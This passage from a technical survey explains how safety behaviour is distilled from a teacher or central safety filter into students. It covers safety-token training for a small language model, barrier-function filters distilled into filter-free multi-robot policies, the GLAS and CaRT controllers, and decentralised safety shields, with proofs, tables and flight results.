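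Early in training, the rescue rate fell steeply as the student's part of the answer grew longer. Liu and colleagues therefore limited answers to lengths at which the teacher could still rescue at least 75% of them. The limit started at 128 tokens and rose to 1,024 as the student improved. For Qwen3-1.7B, this gave an average safety score of 86.1%, compared with 82.8% when the limit was 1,024 throughout. The teacher's labels seem to have done harm in states from which the teacher could no longer recover, whereas DAgger assumes an expert that can label any state the student reaches.

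Finally, a student can match most of its teacher's tokens without matching its decisions. "It is safe to mix these" and "it is not safe to mix these" differ by one word, while two refusals may differ in almost every word. Liu and colleagues sorted the differences between teacher and student into those that concerned safety, such as a turn from complying to refusing, and those that concerned only style or grammar. The safety-related tokens accounted for 7.3% of the total KL divergence. A student could therefore remove more than 90% of its measured imitation error without correcting any of the safety-related differences.

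Training only on the safety-related tokens, about 9 per answer instead of 654, raised the same model's safety score from 83.5% to 89.2%. Combining this with the adaptive length limit raised the score to 91.2%.

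## Distilling a central collision filter into robots that fly without it

Liu and colleagues had to sort a language model's tokens to find the few that decided whether an answer was safe. For robots moving on a flat floor, geometry is enough to define a collision. Two round robots collide when their centres come closer than the sum of their radii, so an engineer can write the condition as a formula, use it to correct a team's actions, and measure how far a student falls short of it. Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, train teams of robots behind a central safety filter and then deploy them without it. They also prove a limit on how close the robots can get to each other, which, unlike DAgger's bound of u·T·ε, does not grow with the length of the episode.

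### The barrier and the central filter

A control barrier function h assigns each state a number that is zero or more in the safe set. For two robots with a radius of 0.15 m, Gadipudi and colleagues use:

h = distance between centres − (0.30 m + 0.20 m)

The barrier h reaches zero when the robots' centres are 0.50 m apart. The robots touch at 0.30 m, which leaves a safety margin of 0.20 m, so a collision means that h has fallen below −0.20 m. Obstacles and walls have barriers of the same kind, with a margin of only 0.075 m.

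As *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) explains, h stays non-negative if every action satisfies a condition on how fast h may fall. In its simplest form the condition is:

dh/dt ≥ −α·h

The gain α is 3 per second here, so the two robots may approach each other at up to 0.9 m/s when h is 0.3 m and up to 0.3 m/s when h is 0.1 m. At h = 0, they may not get any closer.

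The filter takes the actions all the robots propose and finds the closest joint action that satisfies every such condition. Suppose two robots each drive straight at the other at 2 m/s when h is 0.3 m. They are closing at 4 m/s, which is 3.1 m/s too fast, so the filter slows each by 1.55 m/s, to 0.45 m/s. Wang, Ames and Egerstedt (2016), in *Safety Barrier Certificates for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems*, formulated such a filter for robot teams as a quadratic program, which minimises a sum of squares under linear constraints.

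This filter is the centralised expert. It needs every robot's position and proposed action, and it has one constraint for each pair of robots, which makes 3 for a team of three and 190 for a team of twenty. In Gadipudi and colleagues' tests, running the filter once took 0.3 milliseconds for three robots. For twenty it took 16.9 milliseconds, a third of the time between decisions. The student's network takes 0.6 milliseconds per robot, whatever the size of the team. The need to collect every robot's data in one place is therefore still a reason to remove the filter for a team of three, but computing time is not.

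### What a policy fails to learn behind a filter

The obvious approach is to train a policy by reinforcement learning with the filter on and then switch it off. One problem is that the filter can correct different proposals to the same action, which *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls action aliasing. In the head-on encounter, the filter reduces proposals of 1 m/s and 2 m/s to the same 0.45 m/s. The robots then do the same thing and earn the same reward, so the policy never learns that the faster proposal was more dangerous.

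In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of removing a safety filter after training, using a single simulated robot crossing a field of obstacles. A policy trained with the filter reached its goal in 98.8% of trials while the filter stayed on, and in 38.7% once they removed it. Because this policy had learned to rely on the filter, it did worse without it than a policy trained with no safety measures, which reached the goal in 51.4% of trials.

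Their remedy, CBF-RL, also subtracts reward when a proposal breaks the barrier condition or needs correcting. This raised the success rate without a filter to 92.7%. The penalty alone gave 91.9%, so it produced nearly all of the improvement in this test, while the filter mainly prevented accidents during training. The combination had a larger advantage when the robot's motion was noisy, succeeding in 91.7% of runs against 87.6% for the penalty alone. Yang and colleagues also used the method on a humanoid robot, which avoided obstacles and climbed stairs without a filter.

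The other problem is that the training set lacks near-collisions, because the filter prevents them. The driving expert's early braking has a similar effect in the example of the child behind the bus. DAgger would let the student reach near-collision states by itself, but the student would crash there.

Gadipudi and colleagues separate the two problems experimentally. With three robots and four obstacles, the standard reinforcement-learning algorithm soft actor-critic (SAC) collided in 98.3% of episodes after the researchers removed its filter. Implicit Q-learning (IQL) avoids aliasing by learning only from actions that the robots actually executed, and it collided in 8.0% of episodes. But with sixteen robots, both algorithms collided in every episode because the filtered data contained no crowded near-collisions to learn from.

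Other researchers accept the dependence on the filter. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses the same filter in training and deployment, and calls this critical to its method.

### Labels for near-collisions that never happened

Gadipudi and colleagues' remedy is to ask the filter about dangerous states without putting any robot in them. Training works as follows:

1. The team explores with the filter on, and the program stores the corrected actions and their rewards.
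2. IQL estimates how good each stored action was. The student learns to copy these actions, giving more weight to the better ones and to those the filter had corrected.
3. At every update, the program assembles 256 states to label. About 40% are synthetic: it places robots within 0.6 m of an obstacle, a wall or each other, heading towards it. Another 30% are stored states, and the rest are stored states with the positions randomly shifted.
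4. A simple hand-written controller proposes an action for every robot in those states, the filter corrects the proposals, and the student learns to reproduce the result. An extra penalty applies if the student's action breaks its share of a barrier condition.

No robot moves in steps 3 and 4, so the team can learn about near-collisions without risking a collision. But this means the designer has to guess which states the student will reach.

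The hand-written controller steers towards the goal and adds a sideways component when something is in the way. Its formula makes two robots that meet head-on both veer to their left. Because this convention is fixed, like "A always goes first" at the doorway, the students can copy it without exchanging messages.

Each student observes its own goal, the walls, and every robot and obstacle within its sensing radius. For each of these objects, it receives the direction, the size, some information about motion and the value of the barrier. An attention layer combines any number of these entries into a summary of fixed size, so the same network can run in a team of three or twenty.

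### From the training loss to the distance between robots

The proof links four quantities, starting with the distillation loss L. This is the average squared difference between a student's action and its label, measured as a fraction of the maximum speed u_max. For n robots, the size e of the error in the joint action satisfies:

average of e² ≤ n·u_max²·L

The violation ν is how much faster h falls than the barrier condition allows. The label satisfies the condition, so the difference between the student's action and the label limits ν. This limit is e for an obstacle and √2·e for a pair of robots, whose errors can both add to the speed at which they approach each other.

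The last link is from the violation to the barrier itself. Since h is a distance minus a constant, it is a convex function of the robots' positions, and a step in a straight line never leaves h lower than its slope predicts. With a time step Δt, this gives:

hₜ₊₁ ≥ (1 − α·Δt)·hₜ − Δt·νₜ

Here Δt is 0.05 seconds, so α·Δt = 0.15 and each step keeps only 85% of any shortfall from the step before. Adding up the resulting geometric series shows that if the robots start with h ≥ 0 and the violation never exceeds ν_max, then at all times:

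h ≥ −ν_max/α

If a pair starts at h = 0 and violates the condition by 0.3 m/s at every step, the barrier can fall to −0.015 m after one step, −0.028 m after two and −0.080 m after ten, but never below −0.1 m. This drop is at most half of the 0.2 m margin, so the robots don't touch. If the errors simply added up, the margin would be gone after 14 steps, or 0.7 seconds.

The errors don't accumulate because the condition becomes more demanding as the robots get closer. At h = −0.1 m, the condition requires a pair to separate at 0.3 m/s, so a pair that falls short by 0.3 m/s stays at a constant distance. No collision can occur while every violation stays below α times the margin. This limit is 0.6 m/s for pairs but only 0.225 m/s for obstacles, so a constant error of 0.3 m/s could push a robot into an obstacle.

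Earlier work in control theory used the same idea. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) showed that a small enough disturbance enlarges the set in which the system stays, and that a state pushed outside this larger set returns to it. *End-to-End Imitation Learning with Safety Guarantees using Control Barrier Functions* (Cosner, Yue and Ames, 2022) applied this result to a student that copies a robust barrier-function expert from sensor data such as camera images, treating the student's error as the disturbance. The proof requires expert data close to every point on the boundary of the safe set, and a student whose actions change smoothly with the state. Gadipudi and colleagues need neither condition, but their result requires a limit on the violation in every state that the robots visit, whereas DAgger's bound requires only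 an average.

### A label that depends on the neighbour's intentions

The filter uses every robot's planned motion, which a local student cannot observe. Suppose robots A and B have h = 0.1 m between them, so together they may close at 0.3 m/s at most. A's planned motion is to approach at 1 m/s. B's is either to approach at 2 m/s or to stand still, with equal probability, and A cannot tell which. The filter's label for A is to back away at 0.35 m/s if B plans to approach, and to keep approaching at 0.65 m/s if B plans to stand still.

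The student that minimises squared error approaches at the average of the two labels, 0.15 m/s, and misses each by 0.5 m/s. This error is another instance of the imitation gap. Gadipudi and colleagues prove more generally that, while the constraint is active, the expected squared error is at least a quarter of the conditional variance of the neighbour's intended speed along the line between the robots, given what the student observes.

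Safety does not require a match, however. The pair's limit can be split in half, letting each robot approach at up to α·h/2. In the example each half is 0.15 m/s, and A's averaged action uses all of it. If B also stays within its half, the two approach each other at no more than the permitted 0.3 m/s. Gadipudi and colleagues prove that no two robots collide if each one always exceeds its half by less than α/2 times the margin, or 0.3 m/s with their settings. Whether a robot stays within its half depends only on its own action and on its neighbour's distance and direction, which it can observe.

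As with the two merging cars, separate limits are safe only if they are stricter than the joint constraint. For instance, two robots driving one behind the other at 1 m/s keep a constant distance, so the joint constraint allows them to be as close as h = 0. But the follower is moving towards the leader's position at 1 m/s, and its half of the constraint allows this only if h is at least 0.67 m.

In training, Gadipudi and colleagues relax this by measuring each half relative to the pair's average labelled velocity, which would let the pair travel close together. The guarantee still holds under any such shift that adds to one robot's half exactly what it subtracts from the other's. After deployment, neither robot observes the other's label, so they have to rely on what they learned to agree on the shift.

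The result covers collisions only. Two robots that stop on either side of a doorway and wait forever both satisfy their halves.

Equal halves also suit teams of identical robots better than mixed ones. Wang and colleagues divided each constraint in proportion to the robots' acceleration limits, so that an agile robot does more of the avoiding. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Aware Heterogeneous Control Barrier Functions for Decentralized Multi-Robot Safe Navigation*, also account for direction. An equal split can require a car-like robot to move sideways, which it can't do, while a more manoeuvrable neighbour could do more. They assign shares according to how strongly each robot can accelerate along the line between the two. In both methods, each robot still runs its own filter when deployed.

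### Sensing range and braking distance

A student can't respond to a neighbour it doesn't sense, so the proof has to show that it doesn't need to respond until the neighbour comes within its sensing radius. With a radius of 2.5 m, h is at least 2.0 m for any unseen robot. Each robot's half of the constraint permits an approach at 3.0 m/s at that distance, just above the maximum speed of 2.83 m/s (2 m/s along each axis). If the radius were 2.3 m, the permitted speed would be 2.7 m/s, and a robot at full speed could violate its half before it sensed its neighbour. Faster robots therefore need longer-range sensors or a higher gain.

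Methods that learn the barrier itself face the same issue. In *GCBF+* (2024), agents outside the sensing radius don't affect an agent's learned barrier. Zhang, So and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete GCBF Proximal Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Safe Optimal Control*, learn a barrier and a policy together from local observations. Their method doesn't need a known model of the robots' motion or a ready-made controller, both of which Gadipudi and colleagues rely on. Its safety rate in simulation was close to 100%.

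The results above also assume a "single integrator", a robot that reaches its commanded velocity instantly. Real drones have momentum, so the "double integrator" model, in which the command sets the acceleration, is more realistic. In this model, a robot may already be going too fast to stop in time. At 2 m/s, with a maximum deceleration of 6 m/s², it needs 0.33 m to stop.

The filter then has to restrict the approach speed well before the robot reaches the margin, and there may be no acceleration that satisfies every constraint. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studies when such conflicts between safety and actuator limits arise. Gadipudi and colleagues let the filter violate a barrier condition slightly, at a heavy penalty, when it has no alternative. Their proof that training is collision-free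 covers only single integrators, although they recorded no collisions with either model.

For double integrators, their limit on the barrier has an additional term, Γ:

h ≥ −ν_max/(α₁·α₂·(1 + α₁·Δt)) − Γ

The gains α₁ and α₂ are 2 and 4 per second. Γ covers what can go wrong between one decision and the next, mostly because the direction of the obstacle changes as a robot curves past it. It shrinks with the time step and grows quickly with speed. Putting the experiments' settings into the formula gives these values, for comparison with an obstacle margin of 0.1 m:

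| Obstacle radius | Γ at 1 m/s | Γ at 2 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 m (smallest used) | 0.09 m | 0.44 m |
| 1.2 m (largest used) | 0.04 m | 0.14 m |

At 2 m/s, the theorem leaves a collision possible with every obstacle in the arena, even if the student never breaks the barrier condition. The formula is pessimistic, but not enough to dismiss the problem. When Gadipudi and colleagues simulated the worst kind of approach, a fast pass along an obstacle's edge, it used up 0.08 to 0.10 m of the 0.1 m margin. They therefore rely on tests for double integrators, the model used in the ablations, the main tests with larger teams and all the flights.

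### The probability bound at measured values

Nobody can check the violation in every state a robot might visit, so Gadipudi and colleagues also derive a probability from its average. For single integrators, the probability that a given constraint ends in a collision at a given step is at most:

C · (average of ν² over the training states) / (α·margin)²

C measures how well training covered the states that the deployed robots visit. In its basic form, it is the largest ratio, over all sets of states, of how often the robots visit a set to how often training sampled it. If the robots reach states that training never sampled, C is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. Designers can keep C small by choosing the training states well.

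The proof needs only a weaker version, which compares the average squared violation in deployment with the average in training. Measured this way, C was at most 0.83 for obstacles and walls, because the synthetic states contain many near-collisions, but it was as high as 8 for pairs.

The paper's measurements for five robots and four obstacles give a root-mean-square violation of at most 0.05 m/s on the training states. With that value, the bound works out as follows:

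| | One obstacle constraint | One pair constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage C | 0.83 | 8 |
| Tolerance (α·margin) | 0.225 m/s | 0.6 m/s |
| Bound for one step | 4.1% | 5.6% |
| Bound for 1,000 steps | 4,100% | 5,600% |

The bound for a whole episode is the one-step bound multiplied by T, so unlike the distance limit, it grows with the horizon. The obstacle bound passes 100% after 25 steps and the pair bound after 18, both within about a second. Episodes can last 1,000 steps, and guaranteeing a collision probability below 1% for a single obstacle over that time would require a violation below 0.0008 m/s, about 64 times smaller than it was. The students collided in only 0.7% of episodes, so the bound far overstates their risk of collision.

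Starting from the training loss gives an even weaker result. The loss was 0.012, which corresponds to an error of 0.49 m/s in the joint action, and the paper's formula then exceeds 100% for a single step. At these values the training loss certifies nothing about the probability of a collision, although Gadipudi and colleagues write that it certifies the safety of the deployed policy. The measured violations are much more informative.

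Engineers can measure coverage only by letting the robots run without a filter, and it may not hold in a new setting. For example, training states with five robots cannot cover the states that arise with sixteen. When students trained in teams of five ran in teams of sixteen, their violations in deployment rose from 0.05 to 0.17 m/s, and 16.3% of episodes ended in a collision.

Cao and Borrelli (2026), in *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning*, run into a similar limit with a different method. They follow each imitation step with several steps that move the student's actions towards the nearest safe ones. In simulated car racing, this reduced the share of episodes with a violation from 15% to 1% without a filter in deployment. Their theory covers only the states in the training set, and they report that its conditions did not hold in the racing task. They attribute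 the improvement to the data that safer students collected during training.

### An audit of 75 policies

Gadipudi and colleagues checked each step of their proof on 75 trained policies, including some trained by other methods. The inequality between action error and violation held in all 68 million cases they evaluated. For single integrators, the one-step inequality for the barrier held in all 28 million cases before a first collision, and each of the 724 collisions came after a large enough accumulated violation. These inequalities are theorems, so the checks mainly confirm that the proofs and the code agree.

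Among the 21 single-integrator policies, those with a lower distillation loss generally had fewer collisions (rank correlation 0.86). Part of this correlation comes from comparing very different methods, since policies trained without filter labels had both high losses and many collisions.

The average violation can also be misleading. In deployment, a CBF-RL policy had a smaller average violation than the five-robot students, 0.04 m/s against 0.05, but collided in 22% of episodes. Averaging over all the steps probably hid a few large violations, which are the only ones that cause collisions.

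For double integrators, every student trained on filter labels had nearly the same violation on the training states, whatever its loss. In some of the synthetic states, no permitted acceleration avoids a violation, so even the filter's own labels break the condition.

### Collisions with three robots

In the main tests, the robots started on a circle and had to reach the opposite side, so their paths all crossed among the obstacles in the middle. None of the policies had a filter. Each table entry gives the percentage of episodes with a collision, followed by the percentage of robots that reached their goals.

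| Three robots | Student, local view | Student, full view | CBF-RL, local view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 obstacles, single integrator | 0.0 / 100 | 0.0 / 100 | 5.7 / 37.7 |
| 2 obstacles, double integrator | 0.0 / 100 | 0.3 / 100 | 22.7 / 99.3 |
| 4 obstacles, single integrator | 0.0 / 95.4 | 7.3 / 99.7 | 4.7 / 0.0 |
| 4 obstacles, double integrator | 0.0 / 93.4 | 8.3 / 98.9 | 44.0 / 11.4 |

Including two further settings for a single robot, the local students completed 1,800 episodes without a collision. Each setting had 300 episodes, so the true collision rate in any one of them could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. These episodes are still much stronger evidence than the probability bound.

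The second row gives the fairest comparison with CBF-RL, because both methods brought nearly every robot to its goal. With four obstacles, CBF-RL brought few robots to their goals even with its filter on, so it had not learned the task. Yang and colleagues designed CBF-RL for single robots and used a different learning algorithm. With one robot, Gadipudi and colleagues' version of CBF-RL had no collisions with single-integrator dynamics and collided in 2.7% of episodes with double-integrator dynamics.

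Surprisingly, students with a local view collided less often than those with a full view. Gadipudi and colleagues conclude that local sensing is safer, but the students' networks and the form of their input seem to explain the difference better than how much they can see. The full-view students receive a plain list of positions, while the local ones use the attention network and receive the barrier values directly. Another of the paper's experiments gave the attention network an unlimited sensing radius, with four obstacles and double-integrator dynamics. It also had no collisions, and 95.0% of its robots reached their goals.

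This experiment also suggests that the missing information made little difference here. Whether a robot is about to hit something depends on what is nearby, which the local student observes. The driving students faced a harder problem because the child was close enough to matter but hidden from view.

### Which part of the training prevents collisions

Each ablation removed one component, using double integrators trained with three robots and four obstacles. Gadipudi and colleagues then tested the same students, without further training, in teams of sixteen with two obstacles. Entries are again the percentages of collisions and goals reached.

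| Training | 3 robots | 16 robots |
|---|---|---|
| IQL and filter labels (the full method) | 0.0 / 93.4 | 7.0 / 99.6 |
| Filter labels only | 0.0 / 93.2 | 2.0 / 92.6 |
| SAC and filter labels | 0.0 / 95.4 | 13.0 / 99.6 |
| IQL only | 8.0 / 99.9 | 100.0 / 99.9 |
| SAC only | 98.3 / 100.0 | 100.0 / 99.7 |

Almost all of the safety comes from the filter labels. They eliminated collisions for three robots with either learning algorithm, and in the larger team, the student trained only on these labels collided least often. Learning from reward mainly helps the robots reach their goals, because a student trained only on labels can't improve on the hand-written controller that proposes its actions.

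The two parts of the training conflict. Reducing the weight on the filter labels to a fifth of the paper's default raised the share of goals reached by three robots from 93.4% to 97.9%, still without collisions, but it raised collisions in the team of sixteen from 7.0% to 36.0%. A developer who tested only the original team of three would have preferred the more dangerous student. Doubling the default weight was safer, reducing collisions among sixteen robots to 1.3% while barely changing the number of goals reached in either team.

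Students trained with three robots were also tested in teams of up to twenty. Teams of up to eight had no collisions. With random starts and goals, collisions occurred in fewer than 1% of episodes for teams of up to sixteen and in 3.3% for teams of twenty, and over 99% of robots reached their goals. In the circle scenario, where all the robots meet in the middle, collisions appeared in teams of more than twelve. Most collisions were with obstacles, which have the smaller margin.

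### Eighteen flights

For the physical tests, three or five small Crazyflie drones flew at a fixed height among stacks of buckets. They used double-integrator students that had been trained in teams of three, with no further training and no filter. A motion-capture system tracked the drones, and a laptop computed what each one would sense and ran its policy. The flights therefore tested local decisions, but not local sensing or on-board computing.

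In 17 of the 18 flights, every drone reached its goal without touching anything. Eight of those 17 used students with a full view, seven used local students in teams of three, and two used local students in teams of five. If the flights were independent trials of the same system, one failure in 18 would be compatible, at the 95% level, with a true failure rate as high as about 24%.

The real obstacles also left more room for error than those in the simulator. The buckets had a radius of 0.16 m, but the researchers gave the policy a bucket radius of 0.30 m to allow for the drone's size and for errors in its motion. In four flights, a drone's disc entered this larger circle, which would have counted as a collision in simulation, but no propeller came within 3 cm of a real bucket.

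The one contact happened when the obstacles stood in a tight row. Two drones running local student policies met in the central opening, and their target positions converged until the drones touched. Both had followed their commands accurately, so the fault lay with the policy. This was the only flight with that layout, which resembled the doorway more closely than any other test did.

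## Safety checks added after imitation: safety modules, local shields and model checking

The drones in Gadipudi and colleagues' flights had no filter, so their safety depended entirely on what they had learned. An engineer can instead add a check to each robot that corrects the student's actions, or analyse the finished student before deployment. Like the student, a check on the robot can use only that robot's observations. An analysis can use everything the engineer knows, but it usually examines a simplified copy of the student.

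### GLAS: a copied planner with a safety module

In *GLAS*, Rivière, Hönig and colleagues (2020) trained robots to copy a central motion planner using only what each robot can sense. They ran the planner on about 200,000 random problems with 4, 8 or 16 robots among obstacles in an 8-by-8-metre area. They then removed everything outside each robot's sensing radius from the data and used behaviour cloning to train a network on 40 million observation-action pairs.

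The imitation gap also appears here and widens as the area becomes more crowded. With four robots and few obstacles, the network's error was about 1% of the largest action. Adding robots increased the error more than adding obstacles did.

The network's action does not go straight to the motors. Each robot also has a safety module, a fixed formula that pushes it away from nearby objects, and the controller blends the two:

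action = α · (network's action) + (1 − α) · (module's action)

While everything is at a comfortable distance, α is 1 (or just below it in the implementation) and the network is in control. Inside a boundary layer around each object, α depends on how strongly the network's action would reduce the robot's clearance. For a robot with a single neighbour, let b be the speed at which the module pushes it away and v the speed at which the network would approach. With the settings used in simulation, the formula reduces to:

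α = b/(b + v)

Suppose the module's push away from the neighbour, b, is 0.2 m/s and the network's speed towards it, v, is 0.6 m/s. The network's weight α is then 0.25, so the network contributes 0.15 m/s towards the neighbour and the module contributes 0.15 m/s away from it. The robot stops approaching, and the same cancellation happens for any values of b and v. If the network wants to move sideways past the neighbour, v is zero and α is 1, so the module has no effect. The push b is inversely proportional to the remaining distance, so it grows as the gap closes.

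The proof of safety uses a potential that becomes infinite when any two objects touch. The choice of α keeps the robots' actions from raising this potential inside the boundary layer, so it stays finite and no collision occurs. Nothing in this argument depends on how well the network learned. The guarantee therefore covers the deployed controller, including a badly trained network, under these conditions:

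- All objects start farther apart than the boundary layer.
- Each robot fits inside the circle that the formula assumes, and knows the relative position of everything within its sensing radius. If its commands set acceleration instead of velocity, it also needs relative velocities.
- The robots move exactly as the model predicts, and all of them use the same controller.
- The controller updates continuously. A real one updates at intervals, 40 times per second on the drones that Rivière and colleagues flew.

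The formula also puts no upper limit on the module's command, whereas real motors have one. The theorem does not cover reaching a goal. If neighbours push a robot equally from opposite sides, the pushes cancel and α falls to zero, so the robot stands still. The robots can also deadlock at the doorway unless the networks steer them out of the way.

### What the copied planner adds

Rivière and colleagues counted a robot as successful if it reached its goal without a collision. They compared three approaches for robots that reach their commanded velocity instantly, in areas with 2 to 16 robots. GLAS solved almost every case, and its success rate was about 20% higher than that of ORCA, a standard method for local collision avoidance. The third approach kept the safety module but replaced the network with a simple controller that heads for the goal, and its success rate was similar to ORCA's.

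The network has therefore clearly learned from the planner how to avoid getting stuck. Rivière and colleagues did not test the network without the module, so their results do not show how many collisions the module prevented or how much it slowed the robots down.

One version of the network was trained alone and had the safety module added afterwards. The other was trained jointly with the module, by measuring the imitation error after blending their outputs, so the network learned to work with the module. The joint version needed less control effort. In areas more crowded than those in the training data, adding the module afterwards worked better for robots that reach their commanded velocity instantly, while the joint version worked better for robots with momentum. With 32 such robots, twice the largest number in training, the simple goal-seeking controller outperformed both networks.

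GLAS can run on a Crazyflie drone's small onboard processor, where one decision took 3.4 milliseconds with one neighbour and 5.0 milliseconds with three. Up to 12 drones flew among up to three obstacles, and in some tests drones swapped places through a narrow corridor. A motion-capture system supplied the drones' positions, so these flights did not test local sensing either.

### CaRT: following a safe path through disturbances

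GLAS's guarantee assumes that nothing disturbs the robots. A gust can blow a robot into the boundary layer, where the module responds with a strong push away. If the robot can update its command only ten times per second, that push lasts too long and may carry the robot into something else.

*CaRT* (Tsukamoto, Rivière and colleagues, 2023) uses two filters. The safety filter changes the action of a network trained as in GLAS as little as needed to keep the robot safe if nothing disturbs it. The robot computes a safe path from these actions, and the robust filter steers it back towards that path whenever a disturbance moves it away. The robot therefore no longer has to push violently away from the nearest obstacle to resist a gust. Both filters have explicit formulas, so the robot does not have to solve an optimisation problem at each step.

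Without disturbances, Tsukamoto and colleagues prove that the robots never collide. With random disturbances, the theorem gives only a probability of safety at a given time. It limits a robot's average distance from its path, then applies Markov's inequality:

P(distance from path > margin) ≤ (average distance)/margin

If a robot is on average 1 cm from its path and the path leaves a margin of 10 cm, the probability that the robot exceeds the margin at any one moment is at most 10%. Lowering this bound to 1% would require a margin of 1 metre. The bound soon exceeds 100% when added up over a whole run.

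The simulations give much better results than the theorem. Tsukamoto and colleagues ran 50 simulations of each method, in which ten spacecraft in low Earth orbit had to rearrange themselves without colliding. The disturbances were either small or large, and the large ones were five times as strong.

| Method | Disturbance | Success rate | Control effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central planner | none | 100% | 1.26 |
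| Safety filter alone | small | 94.0% | 4.93 |
| Safety and tracking in one optimisation | large | 31.6% | 10.36 |
| CaRT | large | 100% | 5.86 |

CaRT used about 4.6 times as much control effort as the central planner, partly because of the disturbances and partly because each spacecraft had only local information. The table has no result for the safety filter alone under large disturbances, so it does not isolate the effect of the robust filter. However, in a test with six simulated spacecraft, the safety filter alone began to fail as the disturbances grew, but CaRT did not. If the 50 simulations were independent, the absence of failures is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 6% at the 95% level.

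### Permissions that are safe in every combination

GLAS and CaRT rely on formulas for distance and motion. If a problem has a finite number of states and actions, a shield can enforce more general rules. An engineer specifies which states are unsafe and builds a model of what each joint action can lead to. A program then removes every joint action that could lead to an unsafe state, or to a state from which the team could no longer avoid one. It repeats this until no such actions remain. The result is a central shield, which lists the permitted joint actions in each state.

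*Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2021) notes that the computation needed for a single shield over all agents grows exponentially with the number of agents. It reduces this computation by dividing the space into regions, each with its own shield, and agents switch shields at the borders. But each shield still monitors the actions of several agents at once, which is impossible for robots that cannot communicate.

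Local shields give each agent its own list of permitted actions. The team is safe only if every combination of permitted actions is in the central shield. The central shield permits three of the four joint actions at the doorway, all except "both go". As with the merging cars, no pair of local lists can permit exactly those three. The least restrictive safe lists let one robot choose freely and make the other wait, which leaves two joint actions. If ten robots meet at a junction that only one may enter, the central shield permits 11 joint actions, but the best local lists permit only two.

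A fixed order is safe but restrictive. If A has the right of way but waits, B must wait too, even though it could have passed safely.

Without a shield, the two students that learned to flip coins from the priority-bit expert collide in a quarter of encounters and both wait in another quarter. If such a shield replaces every "go" from B with "wait", they never collide, but the share of encounters in which both wait rises to half. A passes in the other half, and B never passes. Further training with the shield in place could teach A to go every time, so that A passes in every encounter.

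### How an algorithm assigns the right of way

Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2022), in *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give an algorithm that turns any central shield into local ones. For each state of the shield and each observed situation, it works as follows:

1. It picks one safe joint action, such as "both wait".
2. It considers adding another action to one agent's list, such as "go" for A.
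3. It checks every new combination this would allow. "A goes, B waits" is safe, so A's list now contains both actions.
4. It repeats the check for the other actions and agents. Adding "go" for B would allow both robots to go, so the algorithm rejects it.

If the algorithm had processed B before A, B would have received the right of way. The starting action and the order are arbitrary, so the algorithm may favour an agent that has little reason to go.

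To keep the local shields synchronised, every agent must also be able to work out the shield's next state after each move without knowing what the other agents did. The algorithm therefore rejects any action that would make the next state ambiguous, even if the action is safe.

Melcer and colleagues prove that the resulting local shields always enforce the original safety rule. If the central shield already consists of independent lists and is never ambiguous, the local shields allow every action it allows. In their experiments, teams with local shields performed about as well as teams with a central one. In a poster on this work, Melcer (2024) reports no collisions in training or evaluation on grid tasks, compared with thousands during training without a shield.

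The shield replaces unsafe actions before they take effect, so the guarantee holds for any policy the agents run, provided the model includes everything that can happen in reality. The agents do not communicate in deployment, but they must all observe the same safety-relevant facts, such as the relative positions of all robots, and many local students do not.

### Choosing or rotating the order

*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) uses an example with the same structure as the doorway. If each agent may take only actions that are safe whatever the other does, both have to wait. Under a contract, A may go if B promises to wait, and the program checks all the promises together before any agent relies on them. The method builds a library of such contracts and learns during training which one gives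 the team the most reward. At a doorway where B usually has the more urgent delivery, it could learn to give B the right of way.

*Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) explains why agents may need promises about how the others will act. It first derives a separate shield for each agent from that agent's view of the problem. Together, these shields are safe, but in practice they often do not exist, because no action is safe against everything the other agents might do.

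Agents that can exchange messages with their neighbours can also take turns. In *Online Synthesis for Runtime Enforcement of Safety in Multi-Agent Systems*, Raju, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2019) let nearby agents share their next few planned moves. If two plans conflict, the agent with lower priority finds another route. Priorities change so that every agent eventually has the highest one, so B would get through the doorway. With 50 agents on a 50-by-50 grid, finding a new route took a few seconds per agent, whereas computing a central shield in advance was impractical for more than four agents on a 5-by-5 grid. That delay would be acceptable for slow warehouse robots but far too long for drones about to collide.

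### Agents that observe different things

When agents observe different facts, deciding whether suitable local shields exist is undecidable in general, so no algorithm can answer correctly in every case. *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2024) presents a method that always finishes but sometimes misses a solution that exists.

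Their example has two agents and two actions, 0 and 1. In one state the agents must choose the same action, and in the other they must choose different ones. Only agent 1 can tell the states apart. If a designer fixes agent 1's action at 0, agent 2 has to choose 0 in the first state and 1 in the second, which it cannot do. Agent 1 has to adapt instead, because it has the information. If agent 2 always chooses 0, agent 1 can choose 0 in the first state and 1 in the second, and the team is always safe.

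An algorithm that chooses lists for each state separately can easily choose wrongly here. Trying every combination takes too long because their number grows exponentially with the number of states. Melcer and colleagues therefore write the problem as a large logical formula and give it to a SAT solver, a program that searches efficiently for values that make the formula true.

An expert that observes everything does not need to distribute the work this way. It might vary agent 2's action between the two states, and a student that copied agent 2's part would then be wrong in one of them. A shield that accounts for the agents' observations can prevent the resulting accident, but the team may then behave quite differently from its expert.

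### Local shields with memory

The permissions in that method depend only on an agent's current observation. Yang and Yoshida (2026), in *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, add memory. In their simplest example, two robots on a small grid cannot see anything, including each other. Every observation is identical, so no rule based only on the current observation can determine when a robot should move. A fixed three-step plan brings both robots safely to their targets, provided each remembers which step it has reached.

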